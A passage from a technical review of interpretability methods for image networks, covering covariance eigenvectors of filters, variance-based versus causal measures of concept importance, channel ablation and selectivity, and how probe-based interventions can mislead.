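|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| First three | 40% | 56% |

A network can therefore learn a task faster because of directions that contain no information about that task. Most of the advantage had disappeared after 1,000 steps.

Maennel and colleagues also checked how reliably CIFAR-10 determines the patch eigenvectors. Without using labels, they computed the eigenvectors for 5 by 5 patches from the first 30,000 images and again from the other 30,000. The inner product between the leading eigenvectors from the two halves was 0.9999996, and for every other matching pair it was above 0.975, which is an overlap (squared inner product) of at least 0.95. By the standard of recovery, 30,000 images are enough to determine all 75 directions.

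The eigenvectors of the trained filters were less consistent. Between two groups of 30 networks trained on random labels, the overlap was 0.95 for the first eigenvector and about 0.4 for the eleventh and twelfth. Each group had only 1,920 filters, while each half of the images had 27 million patches, so a low overlap between trained filters can come from too few filters rather than too few images.

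Close eigenvalues also contributed to the disagreement between the two groups' eigenvectors. The fifth and sixth eigenvalues were 0.107 and 0.104, and each of their eigenvectors had an overlap of 0.74 with its counterpart in the other group. The projection of each onto the plane spanned by both counterparts had a squared length of 0.87, so part of the disagreement was a rotation within that plane.

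### Filters shared between datasets

Some patterns recur across tasks and depths as well as across samples. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet. A convolutional layer has one small grid of weights for each pair of input and output channels. Guth and Ménard averaged over these pairs to get a covariance matrix for the positions in the grid, then computed its eigenvectors.

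From the second layer on, the leading eigenvectors formed nearly the same set of patterns at every depth. The patterns also matched across grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 weights, and across networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Training on ImageNet with random labels produced the same set, slightly distorted. Guth and Ménard compared the patterns only by eye, but similar patterns appeared in so many settings that they are hard to attribute to any particular classification task.

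They then fixed the spatial filters to this shared set and trained only the weights that mix channels. The network kept most of its performance, so most of the task-specific learning must happen in the channel weights.

Channel weights are harder to compare because each network's channels are ordered and mixed arbitrarily. Guth and Ménard first align one network's activations φ(x) with another's, φ′(x), using the rotation A that minimises the average of |Aφ(x) − φ′(x)|². They apply the same rotation to the next layer's weights before comparing eigenvectors. After this alignment, the channel eigenvectors were similar across natural-image datasets well beyond the first few layers, though less so than the spatial patterns. The same alignment could correct for flipped signs and swapped ranks in the second layer of the CIFAR-10 overlap experiment.

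Here the neurons are the samples, and the BBP transition limits which eigenvectors can be estimated from them. If a layer has as many neurons as inputs, Guth and Ménard count part of an eigenvalue as learned only if the eigenvalue exceeds four times the variance of the initial weights.

### What weighting by labels adds

An ordinary covariance matrix converges as the number of images grows, whatever the labels are, so the stability of its eigenvectors is not evidence that they matter for the task.

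By contrast, the true value of the label-weighted moment matrix is zero when the labels are random and centred, so adding images only shrinks the estimate, and its eigenvectors never settle on a fixed direction. If the eigenvectors do settle across samples that share no images, the squared activations must be related to the labels. The shuffled-label baseline proposed for the overlap experiment relies on this difference.

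Even so, a label-weighted eigenvector may not represent anything specific to vehicles or animals. Suppose vehicle photographs just have more contrast, so that the vehicles' average outer product is 1.1 times the animals'. The label-weighted matrix is 0.48 times the difference between the two, or 0.048 times the animals' average outer product. It therefore has the same eigenvectors as the unlabelled matrix.

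A single difference in contrast would produce a series of stable, label-related directions. Scaling every photograph to the same contrast before running the procedure would show how many remain.

### Large directions and important ones

A network can rely equally on two concepts but represent one of them much more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained fully connected networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to answer two independent questions. The easy question was whether a particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new data.

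In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied a network that answered an easy question and a hard one. They measured how much of the total variance in the last hidden layer's activations each answer explained. The easy answer explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard one were no better than chance until they kept at least four.

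The readout can compensate for small activations with larger weights. Suppose one feature is ±3.2 and another is ±1, so their variances are about 10 and 1. Output weights of 0.31 and 1 give both features the same effect on their outputs. Principal component analysis would rank the first feature far above the second, although the network needs both.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both directions. They took the difference between the average activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer to one question without affecting the other, except at very large steps. The answer to the hard question flipped after smaller steps, as expected if its activations were smaller.

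Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard question first narrowed it but did not close it. A network can also compute the hard answer in several ways, which spreads the relevant variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard question first and counted all the activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly for a mathematical reason. If a feature shifts the activations by the same amount whenever it is present, the variance it explains is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of images that contain it. That product is 0.25 for a feature present in half the images and 0.09 for one present in a tenth.

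Architecture can change which concept a network represents most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour was represented most strongly in ordinary convolutional networks and shape in residual networks, even though both learned colour first. When the images contained three objects and the classifications were two-way, the residual networks represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

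These differences affect emergence thresholds. If two features predict the label equally well but one has a tenth of the variance, its correlation with the label, as Neural LoFi defines it, is a tenth as large. With the same noise, it needs 100 times as many images. This factor is smaller if the procedure has already removed the stronger directions. A late rise in an overlap curve may therefore reflect the scale of the activations rather than how hard the concept is to compute.

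Lampinen and colleagues describe a case in which networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easier tasks with the same inputs. Two networks trained on different images could therefore get a low similarity score even if both learned the same hard concept.

### A concept that the output ignores

Suppose a layer has two channels. Channel 1 is +1 for vehicles and −1 for animals, and channel 2 is +1 for blue backgrounds and −1 for all others. The network's output is channel 1, with channel 2 given a weight of zero. A linear probe can decode perfectly whether the background is blue, but setting channel 2 to zero doesn't change any of the network's answers.

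A poorly chosen concept vector, such as one made by subtracting average activations, can make blue look important even here. In the CIFAR-10 test set, 71% of the blue backgrounds that Chiu and colleagues counted belong to vehicles, so channel 1 averages 0.41 on blue backgrounds and −0.40 on the rest. The difference vector is (0.82, 2), or (0.38, 0.93) at unit length. Moving an activation along it raises the "vehicle" score because the vector for blue also has a vehicle component.

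In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found this kind of error in skin-cancer classifiers. They trained one VGG-16 network on photographs without artificial microscope borders, so it could not have learned to rely on them. They then tested it on photographs where the borders were correlated with melanoma. As that correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the border score from linear probes rose to as much as 12% of the total across 18 concepts. The border scores from two kinds of concept activation vector also stayed high.

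Their alternative, ICON, divides a layer's variance jointly among all the concepts and the outcome, and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. It assigned the border less than 1% in the last two layers of this network. As networks were trained with more bordered melanomas, the border's share of the final score among the listed concepts rose from about zero to 43%. ICON found the border in the early layers of both a clean network and one that had learned the shortcut, but only the clean network filtered it out in later layers.

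ICON measures importance by variance, so it has the weakness that Lampinen and colleagues identified. In a hidden layer, a concept with small activations and large output weights would get a low score. Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images with known causes, and it was more accurate than seven other methods in the hidden layers. However, they defined the correct answer as a share of the layer's variance, so this test could not reveal the problem. The problem does not apply to the network's final score, which is a single number, because variance there does measure influence on the output.

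### Removing channels and discouraging selectivity

The most direct test of use is to remove something and measure the damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set whole channels to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the damage with the channel's class selectivity,

selectivity = (m − o) / (m + o),

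where m is the channel's average activation for the class that activates it most, and o is its average over the other classes. A channel that averages 0.6 for ships and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Removing more selective channels tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage. A channel that appears to be a "ship detector" may therefore contribute little to the network's overall accuracy.

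But removing a channel can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes while barely changing overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most channels contributed mainly to a few classes. If removing a channel lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points for ships and raises it by two points for each of the other nine classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. Randomly rotated directions were less specialised than channels, but the two differed little in their effect on overall accuracy.

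Merging the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles would hide even more, since a ship that the network mistakes for an airplane still counts as a vehicle.

Removing a channel also tests a network that learned to work with that channel, and not whether it needed to develop such a channel in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective to

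loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selective channels and a positive α rewards them. On CIFAR-10, a negative α could reduce the average selectivity of a 20-layer residual network by a factor of 2.5 without affecting test accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with only about a 2% change in accuracy. In VGG16, a fivefold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by 0.5%.

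On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% when average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Strongly rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy to about 25%. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks with less selective channels were also more robust to natural image corruptions.

The networks might have moved selectivity from single channels to mixtures of channels, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear mixtures. The penalty reduced the selectivity of these mixtures too, but in the last two convolutional layers the best mixtures were about equally selective with and without it. The experiment shows that networks don't need channels that each favour one class, but it doesn't rule out a need for class-related directions, especially near the output.

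### Tests of concept directions in vision models

A direction can be removed in the same way as a channel. If v is a unit vector and h an activation vector, the new activation is

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

The result of an intervention depends on what the researcher measures afterwards. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used linear probes on a vision transformer's activations to estimate how far away things are. Removing the probe's direction raised the error of its estimates by 49% to 165%, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. But a probe on that layer gives every image the same estimate once its direction is removed, even if the network never used the distance information.

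The effect also grew smoothly as more of the direction was removed, and *From Edges to Depth* argues that this answers the charge of circularity. However, removing a fraction f of any direction multiplies the probe's response by 1 − f, so we would expect the error to change smoothly whether or not the experiment is circular.

Measuring the network's own output avoids this problem. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) removes concept directions from an image network and measures the change in the margin between two class scores, such as "ship" minus "airplane". This tests whether the network uses a concept for a particular decision. The evaluation covers 202 pairs of classes.

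*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* calculates a concept's contribution to a class by multiplying the amount of the concept in an image patch, read with the decoding direction, by the strength of the encoding direction's effect on that class. In the two-channel example, if the encoding direction for blue is channel 2, this effect is zero, however well a probe detects blue.

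In their counting transformer, Huang and Chang also swapped the class token, the vector that determines the network's final answer. Probes on it were about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only when done in the final layers. A concept can therefore become decodable from a vector well before the layer where that vector controls the answer.

Their swaps did not always fully determine the network's answer. In one test, they transplanted a shape's activations from an image with three shapes into an image with one, and the answer changed from 1 to 2 but never reached 3.

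### How interventions mislead

An intervention can fail to remove a concept that the layer stores more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a layer h = (y, y), which stores the concept y twice. A probe may use only the first number. Zeroing that number leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. If the rest of the network uses the second number, its answers don't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need y. If the network relies on the first number instead, it fails even though y is still available.

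Jiang found the same problem in trained sequence models. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe was still 100% accurate. Jiang therefore removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Channels in a convolutional network can be redundant too, although these experiments did not use image models.

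Jiang also found that, in every pretrained model tested, probes were most accurate several layers after the point where removing a single direction did the most damage. The two methods would therefore assign the same concept to different layers.

However, removing everything that predicts a concept can also remove features that are only correlated with it. In the two-channel example, a probe for blue would first find channel 2. After channel 2 is removed, channel 1 still distinguishes blue backgrounds from others with about 70% balanced accuracy, because blue backgrounds usually appear with vehicles. The procedure would then remove channel 1 as well, and the classifier would fail even though it never used blue. Comparing the damage with the effect of removing random subspaces doesn't fix this. The probes need images in which background and object vary independently.

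Interventions can also create activations that no real image produces. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(channel 2 − 2). Channel 2 is always −1 or +1 on real images, so the unit outputs zero. If a researcher raises channel 2 to 3, the unit outputs 1 and may change the network's answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this a hidden pathway and suggests restricting altered activations to weighted averages of real ones from the intended class.

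That restriction would prevent the jump to 3, but it isn't always enough. Zero is the average of channel 2's two real values, but no real image produces it, so setting the channel to zero would activate a unit that responds only when channel 2 is near zero and had never been active before. The replacement value also matters in practice. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a channel at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero.

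Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention on one feature may overwhelm the others, making that feature look like the only one that matters. Researchers usually use principal components, regression or clustering to choose which directions to test, so they may never test an important direction with little variance.

Changing a direction that responds to only one concept may still affect several others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this in language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. Most of the features they extracted were sensitive to a single property of a sentence, such as its tense or sentiment, but changing a feature often altered other properties. To show that a vehicle direction is specific, a researcher would have to measure how changing it affects other concepts as well as the vehicle score.

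Comparing the effects of removing a direction across training-set sizes also requires removing random directions of equal variance, because some networks are more fragile than others. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on partly random labels lost training accuracy faster as channels were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised worst were also more fragile than the five that generalised best. A network trained on 300 images may likewise be more fragile than one trained on 30,000, regardless of what it has learned about vehicles. For example, removing a vehicle direction might lower accuracy by 10 points in the first network and 5 in the second, while removing random directions lowers it by 8 points and 1 point. The vehicle direction's additional effect would then be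 2 points in the first network and 4 in the second.
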